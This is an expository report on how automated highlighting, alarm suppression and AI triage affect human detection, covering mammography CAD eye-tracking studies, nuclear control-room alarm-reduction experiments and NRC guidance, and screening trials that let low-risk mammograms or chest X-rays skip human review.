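Eye-tracking suggests that one reason people miss unmarked targets is that they search less of the image. In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had volunteers look for a faint target in a noisy image. Some volunteers saw marks on 75% of the targets and 10% of the other shapes. When the marks showed possible target locations, people performed better overall but missed more of the unmarked targets than people who worked without marks. They also looked at less of the image. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify what they had found. People again looked at less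 of the image, but the marks brought no clear benefit and no significant loss on unmarked targets, so searching less doesn't always lead to more misses.

Radiologists behave similarly with current AI software. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts more accurately, spent longer looking at the areas that contained cancer, and covered less of the breast overall. This is efficient when the software has marked the cancer, but an unmarked cancer may lie in the part that the radiologist skipped.

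Radiologists can also miss cancers after looking at them. In the Swedish comparison by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, false alarms fell sharply when radiologists had AI marks, so they probably saw some of the 39 cancers that they missed only with the marks, but dismissed them under a stricter criterion. Telling radiologists to look at the whole breast would not recover these cancers. Researchers can use eye-tracking to separate them from cancers missed because of a shorter search, by checking whether the radiologist's gaze rested on each one.

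### The dispute over degrees of automation

These experiments are part of a wider debate about whether more automation does more harm when it fails. Wickens compares automation to a tree felled by a lumberjack, which falls harder the taller it is. On his scale, the degree of automation rises as a machine does more of the work and as it moves from assessing a situation to deciding and acting.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance after a failure declined. Wickens calls the effect on situation awareness weak, though statistically significant, and notes that the correlation doesn't prove that lost awareness caused the poorer response to failures.

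In an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, people moved the arm by hand, by hand with an orange line that showed the path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly for six trials, but on the seventh it had the wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. The autopilot gave the best results when it was right and the worst when it was wrong. The line alone improved routine performance, and it did little harm when it was wrong, presumably because people who still had to steer watched where the arm was going.

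Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that such findings have not carried over to complex work. Only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used non-students, and one of those gave military participants tasks outside their own field. Jamieson and Skraaning compare these four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of the five studies, got worse in another and did not change reliably in the other three. Of the four studies that measured situation awareness, three found no effect, while in the nuclear experiment awareness improved as more of the operators' procedures were automated.

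This is a strong objection to predicting how professionals will perform from experiments with students, but it leaves open what professionals do when automation fails. Only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, reported how people performed once they had to take over from the automation, and it found no reliable effect. The scoring method also counts any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie, so a small experiment can easily record "no effect" when there is one. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves doubt that the method supports conclusions about performance, workload or awareness.

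Neither side compared highlighting with filtering directly, because most of the experiments compared automation that helps with information to automation that decides or acts. But Wickens does put displays on the same scale, ranking a collision-avoidance display that shows only the most likely threat as more automated than one that shows all nearby traffic. By that reasoning, filtering should help more than highlighting when the software is right and hurt more when it is wrong.

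No experiment is needed to show that removing a threat from the display is harmful, but the benefit of filtering is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning's objection also applies to filters. Even if students respond faster to a shorter list, a trained crew may not, because it may already know how to ignore the unimportant items.

### Measures that keep people checking

Warning people that the software makes mistakes is easy but seems to do little. Conejo's pilots received a warning, and so did the headset students whose cues were sometimes wrong. Yeh and Wickens's participants did rely less on a cue that was wrong a quarter of the time, but designers wouldn't make software less accurate to keep operators alert. Giving the error rate for each kind of signal may work better than a general warning, because operators would know where to look, although none of these experiments tested it.

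Adding more marks does not reliably help either. Conejo also highlighted a landmark on the way to the target, always correctly, so that pilots could notice when the marked target was in the wrong place. This generally did not reduce the harm from wrong highlighting. Warden gave people two cues at once, one for the general direction and one for the exact location. They followed wrong cues slightly more often than people did with a single cue.

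People catch more errors when the evidence they need is in front of them. The picture in Warden and colleagues' experiment more than tripled the share of wrong cues that people rejected, but slowed them down. Wickens reports a similar benefit in a simulation with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. Software advised them how to keep aircraft apart, and after several blocks of perfect advice it recommended a manoeuvre into the path of another aircraft. Half the participants had an extra display showing a side view of the aircraft with their altitudes. These participants coped much better with this first failure and knew more about the traffic. This software gave advice rather than selecting information, but the result supports keeping the relevant raw data beside the automation's output.

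Operators' training can include examples of the automation failing. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked the software's later advice more thoroughly, but the training did not remove the risk of following a wrong diagnosis. Months of correct advice may weaken the effect, so a designer would also need to know whether it lasts.

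Accountability can also help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Radiologists and air defence crews already answer for their decisions, so added accountability may help them less.

Operators can also search before they see the marks, which gives them an unaided look at every item. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?* with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This independence helps only where their own judgement is good enough. Searching first also requires an initial pass through all the data, so it suits a mammogram better than a radar picture that changes by the minute.

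On a busy display, giving operators more time may be the most useful measure. If someone else took over some of the radar operator's duties, so that the operator had 60 seconds of every two minutes for the green aircraft instead of 30, the operator could examine all 92 in just over nine minutes, before any aircraft 12 minutes away could arrive. With the same 80% chance of recognising a threat, *u* would rise from 0.52 to 0.80.

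## Reducing alarms in control rooms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Operators could silence the horns, but the same button stopped all the lights from flashing, according to a 2000 report on alarms by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The crew told investigators that the constant buzzing and flashing had made their work harder.

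A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The Commission noted that Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer, had recognised the danger of too many alarms during design but never resolved the problem.

The flood of alarms was only one of several problems. The President's Commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, and it criticised their training and procedures as well as the control room. Even with fewer alarms, the panel would not have shown directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. The operators had to infer this from the pressure and temperature readings.

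Alarm floods also happen when a plant shuts down safely. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003) explains that designers usually define alarms for a plant running steadily at full power. When the reactor trips (shuts down quickly), many readings leave their full-power range even if everything works as it should. At one plant, about 125 alarms, a third of those on the panel, go off within ten minutes of an uncomplicated trip. Four real trips at two plants each produced 127 to 520 alarm events, counting both new alarms and those that cleared. Operators typically ignore the alarms at first, work from other displays and their emergency procedures, and go through the alarms once the flood subsides.

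### Rules for reducing alarms

Software can use rules to identify less important alarms. The designer decides separately whether to filter, suppress or lower the rank of those alarms. The 2000 NRC report gives an example of each kind of rule, and each kind could hide something useful in some cases.

A plant-mode rule suppresses alarms for conditions that are normal in the plant's current state. Low pressure is a fault at full power but expected during start-up, so the software holds back the low-pressure alarm until start-up is over. If a valve left open keeps the pressure from rising during start-up, the crew gets no alarm. The software may also have the wrong plant mode. The rule that silenced the stall warning on the Air France A330 when measured airspeed fell below 60 knots had a similar weakness.

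Another rule drops an alarm as redundant once a more serious one goes off for the same reading. A steam generator, the vessel where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbines, may have a "high" and a "high-high" water-level alarm, and the second would replace the first. But the crew can use the time between the two alarms to judge how fast the water is rising, and a rise that takes 20 seconds requires a different response from one that takes 20 minutes. The software also has to restore the "high" alarm if the level falls back between the thresholds, or the crew may think the level has returned to normal.

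Cause-and-consequence rules show the alarm for a cause and hide the alarms for its effects. When a pump trips, the flow through it falls, so the software shows "pump trip" and hides "low flow". Suppose a standby pump then starts but the flow stays low because a pipe is leaking. The low-flow alarm is now the best clue to the leak, but the software still hides it because the first pump tripped. Operators may also use the low-flow alarm to confirm that a pump has tripped, because a pump-trip alarm alone could come from a faulty sensor.

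A relative-significance rule drops alarms about minor faults during a major event. If a reactor fails to shut down automatically when it should, the software might hide alarms about small disturbances in the steam and turbine systems. This helps the crew concentrate on the reactor, but one of those small disturbances may affect equipment they are about to use.

Designers can also merge alarms from duplicate equipment. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of an engineering colloquium describes a principle of "one cause, one alarm", which reduced the number of alarms for four redundant sets of reactor-protection equipment from 696 to 233. A merged alarm is easier to read, but the operator can't tell a real fault from one bad sensor unless the alarm also shows how many of the four sets agree.

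Some rules add alarms instead of removing them. For example, software can warn the crew if the control rods have not all dropped fully into the reactor within a set time, or if an alarm that normally follows a trip does not appear. These warnings can be valuable because people find it hard to notice that something is absent from a long list, but they also give the crew more alarms to read.

A system that combines many of these simple rules may be complex. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report warns that operators may be unable to interpret it in the short time they have to act. They need to know why an alarm is missing as well as why one is present.

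### Experiments from 1982 to 1992

Most of the early experiments changed the alarm rules and the display together. The NRC report reviews several of them, starting with work at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway.

In 1982, Marshall asked students at Halden to identify disturbances from still pictures of alarm lists. Filtering made them more accurate for some disturbances but no faster. Baker and colleagues (1985) then ran a more realistic test, in which seven two-person crews worked through 12 simulated scenarios. The crews used an unfiltered text display modelled on a conventional alarm panel, a filtered text display, and a filtered display that added diagrams of the plant. The filter removed about half the alarms, and the crews could not get them back.

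Filtering had little effect on how well crews detected events. Crews detected 81% of events early in a scenario but only 51% of late events, when many alarms were already active. None of the three systems solved this problem. However, Baker's experiment did not include an unfiltered display with diagrams, and the unfiltered text display imitated a panel. The NRC report therefore concludes that the results cannot separate the effect of filtering from the effect of the display.

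Removing half the alarms may also have been too little to help. If a trip produces 520 alarm events in ten minutes, halving them leaves 260. The pipeline and refinery operators in Buddaraju's experiment took almost 26 seconds over each alarm at the highest rate, so they could deal with about 23 in ten minutes. Getting down to that number would mean removing 96% of the events. This comparison is rough, because the 520 events include alarms that cleared and the operators' tasks were different, but it shows that a large percentage reduction can still leave a crew with far more than it can read.

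Higher reductions are possible. *Practical alarm filtering*, an article from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, describes software that removed 90% of the alarm messages in a chemical plant. In the example, that would leave 52 messages, still more than twice what the operators could handle, and the rules would have to judge each of the 468 discarded messages correctly. A designer therefore can't tell from the percentage removed whether operators will find more faults.

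Mitsubishi tried ranking alarms instead of removing them. Its Dynamic Priorities Alarm System lit alarm tiles in red for faults that needed action, yellow for cautions and green for status information. In a preliminary study, operators had preferred to see the status information rather than have the software filter it out. Fujita (1988, 1989) then had nine three-operator crews use this system and one without its features.

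The crews were no quicker to identify the first fault, but they detected a second malfunction significantly sooner in three of four scenarios and acted sooner in two. Fujita attributed this to the system making operators less fixated on the first fault. This is the best early evidence that making less important alarms less prominent, without removing them, helps with the late events that Baker's crews missed.

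Fink and colleagues (1992) tested alarm suppression for EPRI with 15 licensed operators, using a simulator of the alarm system alone. One of the screen displays left out the alarms that normally follow a reactor and turbine trip. With this display, operators missed half as many "maverick" alarms (those that do not normally follow a trip) as they did with an ordinary tile panel. The two conditions differed in both the type of display and the set of alarms, but the move to a screen is unlikely to explain the improvement, because operators in the same tests generally got information faster from conventional tiles than from screens.

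One operator objected that the timing of some normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening. A turbine trip that comes just before a reactor trip, for instance, suggests a different cause from one that comes just after. Suppressing normal alarms made unusual ones easier to find but hid this order of events.

EPRI later described a method that can make unexpected alarms stand out without removing any from the list. Engineers compared the alarm records of three trips at a plant and treated any alarm that appeared in at least two of them as expected. They could then either remove the expected alarms or keep the complete list and highlight the rest. The highlighted list preserves the order of events but is much longer. EPRI recommended it as a cheaper first step than reviewing every alarm in a plant, and estimated that such a review would cost at least $200,000 to $300,000.

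### The Brookhaven experiment

O'Hara's group at Brookhaven designed its experiment to separate effects that earlier studies had mixed together. Twelve operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked in pairs, one responsible for the reactor and the other for the turbines. They averaged about ten years' control-room experience. The researchers trained them for several days and tested them on Halden's full control-room simulator, which modelled a plant the operators already knew.

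The experiment had three levels of alarm reduction. At the first level, the software showed every alarm. At the second, it identified nuisance alarms, using plant-mode rules, short time delays and a rule that separated status messages from real alarms. This cut the number of alarms by about 50%. At the third, it also identified redundant alarms, using the rules for multiple thresholds and for causes and consequences, which brought the reduction to about 75%.

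The software either suppressed the alarms it had picked out or moved them to a low-priority list on separate screens, where they appeared without a sound. The study also used three types of display. One showed about 1,400 alarms as tiles in fixed positions across eight screens. A mixed display used tiles for the important alarms and message lists for the others. The third combined message lists with alarms drawn on diagrams of the plant. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight.

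| Display | All alarms shown | About 50% moved to a separate list | About 50% suppressed | About 75% moved to a separate list | About 75% suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles only | Tested | – | Tested | – | – |
| Tiles and message lists | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Plant diagrams and message lists | – | – | Tested | – | – |

Each crew completed 16 trials, two for each combination, for a total of 96. In each pair, one scenario was simpler, such as a turbine trip, and the other was more complex, such as a ruptured steam-generator tube. Scenarios lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers recorded the state of the plant and compared each crew's actions with what experts considered ideal. They also paused each scenario three times, blanked the screens and asked the operators what had happened, what was happening and what would happen next.

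The crews detected and handled every disturbance. No feature of the alarm system had a significant effect on the state of the plant, and the effects on the crews' actions were modest and sometimes puzzling. With the mixed display, crews scored an average of 68 for their actions when the software removed about 50% of the alarms and 76 when it removed about 75%, but they scored about as well when it removed none. If removing more alarms steadily improved performance, crews should have scored lowest when none were removed.

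The effect of the display depended on the scenario. In simpler scenarios, crews averaged 88 with tiles alone and 75 with the mixed display. In complex ones, the averages were 70 and 73. A fixed panel may be quick to read when few tiles are lit but lose that advantage when many are.

Early in a scenario, operators had better situation awareness with suppression than with the separate list, but later they had worse. The researchers could not explain this, and no other measure suggested that suppression caused difficulty. The result does fit what operators said. At the start of a disturbance they wanted to see which alarms were active and where, and later they wanted the sequence, which suppression leaves incomplete. The researchers ran many statistical tests and accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance, so a single finding like this needs repeating.

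O'Hara's group concluded that flaws in the experiment probably had not hidden larger effects. All the alarm systems were well designed, and the control room gave operators many other sources of information. When the message lists filled up, operators switched to the tiles or the plant diagrams. One operator stopped using the alarms once he knew what the disturbance was. In an older control room with fewer alternatives, the choice of alarm system might matter more. With only six crews, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences.

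### What the operators preferred

The operators' preferences were much clearer than the differences in their performance. All 12 ranked the unreduced alarms last, and ten ranked the largest reduction first. Ten also preferred suppression to the separate low-priority list. They said the list rarely contained anything useful, could distract them and might be mistaken for the main list. They would rather call up the hidden alarms when they wanted them.

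The operators did not want the software to eliminate alarms. After a reactor trip, they use many of the alarms as a checklist to see whether valves, pumps and other equipment have responded correctly, and one operator said that checking is difficult without them. Several worried that the maximum reduction might remove something important, and one wanted it only if its logic was completely correct. They also opposed letting operators change the level of reduction during a shift, because a colleague who did not know about the change could misread the display.

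These preferences are evidence against a simple rule that everything should stay visible. Parasuraman and colleagues asked that operators keep access to the raw data, and these professionals thought a list they could call up gave them enough access. They saw a constantly visible list of minor alarms as a drawback, even on its own screen.

The experiment did not test the most obvious alternative, leaving minor alarms in their usual places but making them less prominent. Operators who disliked a second list might have accepted dim tiles, much as Mitsubishi's operators had preferred coloured status tiles to filtering. Preference can also differ from performance. The operators preferred suppression even though their situation awareness was worse with it late in the scenarios.

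Suppressing an alarm is less drastic than removing an aircraft from a radar screen. An alarm is a kind of highlighting, since software compares a reading with a limit and draws attention to the reading when it crosses the limit. If the software suppresses a "low flow" alarm, an operator can still see the low reading on the plant diagram. Removing an aircraft from the screen also hides its position, height and speed.

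The flow reading protects the crew only if someone looks at it. A plant has too many readings for operators to watch them all, which is why it has alarms. A designer who suppresses an alarm should find out whether the crew would look at that reading anyway, for instance because a procedure requires them to check it after every trip.

### What six crews cannot show about rare misses

Across the 16 disturbances, operators named no important information that the rules had removed. This supports using the rules in similar disturbances but provides little evidence about rare errors. All 96 trials used the same 16 disturbances, and repeating one with another crew mainly tests the crew rather than the rules. If the rules hid something important in one disturbance in 50, there would be a 72% chance (0.98^16) that 16 disturbances chosen at random would include no such case. Even if the rules failed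 in one disturbance in six, that chance would be about 5%.

The operators also could not easily judge what was missing. With suppression, they saw the hidden alarms only if they asked for them. They believed that nothing important had been removed largely because they noticed no important alarms in the trials with the separate list. But they found that list distracting and of little use, so they may not have read it closely.

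The experiment also couldn't measure how well retrieval works as a safeguard. If the hidden alarms never included one that mattered, the crews had no signal to find there, so the results can't be used to estimate *r*, the chance that operators open the hidden list, or *s*, the chance that they then spot the signal. Measuring these would require scenarios in which a rule hides the alarm that the crew needs, such as the low-flow alarm when a pump has tripped and a pipe is leaking.

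A failure that occurs in one disturbance in 50 could still matter to a company with many plants. If each of 20 plants has two large disturbances a year, the rules would hide something important about once every 15 months. Most of those cases might be harmless, because crews have other displays and procedures. But the company could not learn whether they were harmless from an experiment in which no such failure occurred.

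### Current guidance

The NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000) used the Brookhaven results to revise the criteria the agency's staff use to judge alarm designs. It concluded that recent research had strengthened the case for reducing alarms, and for giving operators both access to suppressed alarms and the information to check whether an alarm is valid. Under the agency's existing criteria, reduction methods should not be so complex that operators struggle to judge the resulting alarms. If operators can change the settings, the display should show which ones are in use.

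Under the guidelines, alarms should be few enough that the crew can detect, understand and act on the important ones in time. The guidelines do not set a target for reduction, and O'Hara's group said that neither its own experiment nor earlier research could establish how large a reduction this requires. A supplier's claim that a design removes 75% of alarms is therefore not evidence that the design meets the criterion.

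The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a fourth revision of its design review guidelines in January 2026. The agency made minor updates to five sections and added one on how a control room's displays and controls work together. The alarm section received only general changes to wording and format, so the agency's 2020 advice on when to filter alarms and when to suppress them still stands.

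In December 2025, the NRC also issued a report on how plant staff manage failures in displays and digital instruments. Alarm-reduction rules depend on sensors, so a faulty sensor can trigger a false alarm or make the software hide a real one. The report's guidance appeared in a draft in 2010, and the agency had already included it in its 2020 edition.

In the oil, gas and chemical industries, the international standard IEC 62682 and its American counterpart, ISA-18.2, use "suppression" for any method that stops an alarm from reaching the operator while its cause is still present. They distinguish three forms. An operator can shelve an alarm for a limited time, for example while a known fault awaits repair. Designers can build in suppression that depends on the state of the plant, as the plant-mode and cause-and-consequence rules do. Staff can also take an alarm out of service, usually for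 maintenance.

These categories are based on who hid an alarm and why, whereas the nuclear guidelines classify it by whether operators can get it back. A buyer needs both kinds of information. An operator who has shelved an alarm knows it exists, but the operator on the next shift may not, and everyone on shift may have missed an alarm that the software suppressed automatically.

Process-industry guidance also treats alarm reduction as ongoing work. EEMUA (2024), an association of companies that use industrial equipment, organises the latest edition of its alarm guide around a repeated plan-do-check-act cycle. HPOG's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness* (2016) explains why reducing the number of alarms is not enough by itself. Reviewers following it set priorities first and then assess how usable each alarm is.

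Reviewing alarms one by one can fix problems that suppression would only hide. At Three Mile Island, 52 alarms were always lit. A rule could have taken them off the panel, but some may have had limits set too close to normal operation, and others may have marked faults that nobody had repaired. If engineers correct the limits and repair the faults, these alarms go out and software doesn't need to filter them.

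## Deciding whether a case can skip human review

When software suppresses a low-flow alarm, an operator can still find the flow reading on a plant diagram. Screening programmes seldom have a second source like this. Their software filters whole cases, such as one woman's mammograms or one suitcase, and nobody examines any part of a case it removes. But removing a case takes away less context than removing an item from a shared display. A radiologist can judge one woman's mammograms without seeing the next woman's, whereas a radar operator needs to see the airliners to notice that a small aircraft is out of place.

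Letting some cases skip human review is appealing because nearly every case is normal and many countries are short of radiologists. In Sweden and Germany, radiologists reading without AI find cancer in about five or six of every 1,000 women they screen.

### Four uses of a risk score

Suppliers use the word "triage" for several designs that treat a low-scoring case very differently.

Some software only reorders the queue. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a Singapore clinic where, since January 2025, radiologists have reported every chest X-ray, on the same day if the software rates it abnormal and by the following day if it doesn't. The clinic's doctors may act on a "normal" rating before the report arrives, so a wrong rating could mislead them for a day. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, use a score to get women with high-risk mammograms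 to further tests sooner, according to ICT&Health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026).

A programme can also give low-scoring cases fewer readers. In European screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that the second reader finds an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. Where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, a programme can't remove a reader without skipping human review altogether.

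Labelling a case as probably normal doesn't change how many people read it, but it may affect how carefully they look. Ruling a case out is filtering, because nobody reads it.

| Design | Who reads a low-scoring case | What happens to a cancer that the software scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the queue | The usual readers, later | They can find it after a delay |
| Fewer readers | One radiologist instead of two | One radiologist can find it |
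| Labelling as normal | The usual readers, who see the label | They can find it if they look closely despite the label |
| Ruling out | Nobody | It stays hidden until symptoms appear or the next screening |

### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial used an AI score to decide how many radiologists would read a breast screening examination. Four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading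 the images without them.

Radiologists read every examination under this protocol. The software gave no score for 368 women, whose mammograms received standard reading. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, including those at meetings to settle difficult cases, which was 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, and the numbers of false alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765.

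Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but they did not show that it lowered the rate.

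Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so finding more at screening raises it even if just as many appear later. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78%.

Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Radiologists would probably have found some of the other extra cancers at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, AI support did not increase detection of the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind least likely to spread.

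The trial changed the number of readers and, at the same time, gave them AI scores and marks. Its results therefore support the two changes together, but they can't show that one reader is as good as two. Two readers with the same AI support might have found more.

An earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues reported results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, which gives some idea of what ruling cases out would have missed.

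| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the examinations scoring 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of the readings that remained. They would have found 238 cancers instead of 244, still more than the 203 found in the group without AI.

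Radiologists can also act on information that an image score doesn't include. Among women whose mammograms had a single reading, radiologists recalled 440 for more tests, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that rules cases out needs another way to identify women with symptoms. It also needs to check each type of cancer separately, because an overall detection rate would hide a weakness in detecting one type. The AI group had more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 compared with 40. That difference could easily be chance, but lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram.

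### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software labelled 57% of examinations as normal in the list of cases to be read. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but did not mark them for the reader at first. If the reader judged one of them unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning that showed the suspicious area and prompted the reader to reconsider. Two radiologists still read every examination, including those labelled normal.

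The study was not randomised. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI software, and some used it for examinations labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. That left more cancers in the group read without AI. After adjustment for this habit, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and the share of women recalled was about the same. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment.

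The warning appeared 2,233 times. Readers changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Among the 154,891 examinations labelled normal in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers, or about one in 7,700.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have fallen by 15% and readings by 57%.

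The gain in detection comes from the warning, so it isn't a reason to leave cases unread. A programme could keep the warning, continue to read every examination and find the 20 cancers as well. Ruling out should therefore be compared with labelling, with the warning in both. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had the "normal" label, so ruling those cases out would have avoided 1,885 false alarms and missed 20 cancers, or 94 false alarms avoided per missed cancer. By the European ratio that Fan and colleagues used, one missed cancer is as bad as 111 false alarms, so ruling out would do slightly more harm than good, before counting the time saved.

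The count of 20 may also be too low, because the label may have made readers less thorough. The median reading took 16 seconds for an examination labelled normal and 30 seconds for one with neither a label nor a warning. In the group read without AI support, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal. At that rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. Both counts are small, the groups weren't randomised, and some radiologists in the comparison group had seen the label before switching software. But an estimate of how many cancers a programme would miss by skipping human review is likely to be somewhat low if it comes from labelled cases, because the label tells readers there is probably nothing to find.

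### Mammograms that nobody would read

Researchers first tested ruling out on stored images. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reviews a simulation in which software cleared the normal mammograms and recalled the most suspicious ones, and radiologists read the rest. Their workload fell by 62.6% with no unacceptable loss of sensitivity. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish simulation in which software could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. That study included only 547 women with cancer, too few to exclude the possibility of missing one cancer in several thousand examinations, the rate later seen in Sweden and Germany.

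A trial in Córdoba, Spain, has since tested the design prospectively on 31,301 women, using the same software as the Swedish trial. Examinations that the software rated low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this reduced the workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

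*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, published by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, states that every examination in the trial also went through standard double reading. No woman therefore had to depend on the software's rating, and the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women.

The detection rates imply that the AI strategy found about 31 more cancers overall, after subtracting any it missed. If it missed ten cancers that standard reading would have found among the low-risk examinations, it would have had to find 41 others to end up 31 ahead. A hospital considering this design should ask how many cancers it would miss as well as how many more it would find, because the additional detections don't help the women whose cancers are missed.

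The trial's results for two types of imaging help separate the effects of removal and support. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional image of the breast, neither changed much, although the workload fell by 65.5%. Leaving an examination unread can't reveal a cancer in it, so the gain in mammography must have come from how radiologists read the remaining cases. The tomosynthesis result is closer to the effect of removal alone, which is much less work for about the same detection.

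Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, included a more extreme design in which software was the only initial reader and radiologists discussed only the cases it flagged. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this design found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Software plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. Software alone met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists, though the interval is consistent with finding up to 7% fewer cancers.

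The number of cancers a filter misses also depends on which cancers are counted. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports AI scores for 1,254 cancers on a ten-point scale. Of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 26 (2.7%) scored 7 or below, as did 109 (36%) of the 305 interval cancers. A filter set at that level would hide 135 cancers, but radiologists had already missed 109 of them when they read the mammograms. The filter would therefore lose 26 cancers compared with current practice, but 135, or nearly 11% of the total, compared with a perfect test.

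### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are harder to clear than mammograms because the software has to exclude dozens of conditions. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* compiles 11 studies in which software sorted normal images from abnormal ones. The results vary between studies, and only two, from Moscow and Singapore, were prospective.

| Setting | X-rays | Rated normal by the software | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Abnormal X-rays among those rated normal |
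|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa centres, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33% | 1 in 1,000 |
| General population, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 2.4% | 1 in 20 |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 8.0% | 1 in 49 |

The last two columns measure different things. In India, 99.9% of the images that the software cleared were normal, yet it missed a third of the abnormal ones. Abnormal images were so rare that even poor software could clear almost only normal images. The Singapore software missed only 2.4% of abnormal images, but one in 20 of the images it cleared was abnormal, because hospital patients are often ill. A buyer needs both figures for the population the software will screen.

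The Moscow result is less certain than it looks. Vasilev and his co-authors reported clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of cases, or about 290 images. To calculate sensitivity, the review assumes that every image the software did not clear was abnormal. On that assumption, 45% of the X-rays were abnormal and there were no false alarms, although the same review gives the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. If 5% were really abnormal, 290 misses would be about 1% of them, which might still be acceptable but is ten times the 0.1% in the table.

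Most studies judged the software against radiologists' reports, so an abnormality that both missed counted as a correct decision. Those reports can be a weak standard. In a Danish study in the review, the software caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while the hospital's original reports caught 72.3%. To catch 99.1%, however, the software could clear only 28% of the normal images.

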